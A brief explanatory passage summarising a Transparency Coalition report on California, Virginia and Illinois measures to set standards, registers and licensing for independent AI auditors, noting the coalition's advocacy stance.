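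The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that a new California law, SB 813, has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verifiers. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme. The coalition gave evidence in favour of such measures, so it is not a neutral observer. The working groups may decide who is qualified to audit long before they agree on what tests an auditor must run. Illinois needs an answer about the tests by January 2028.
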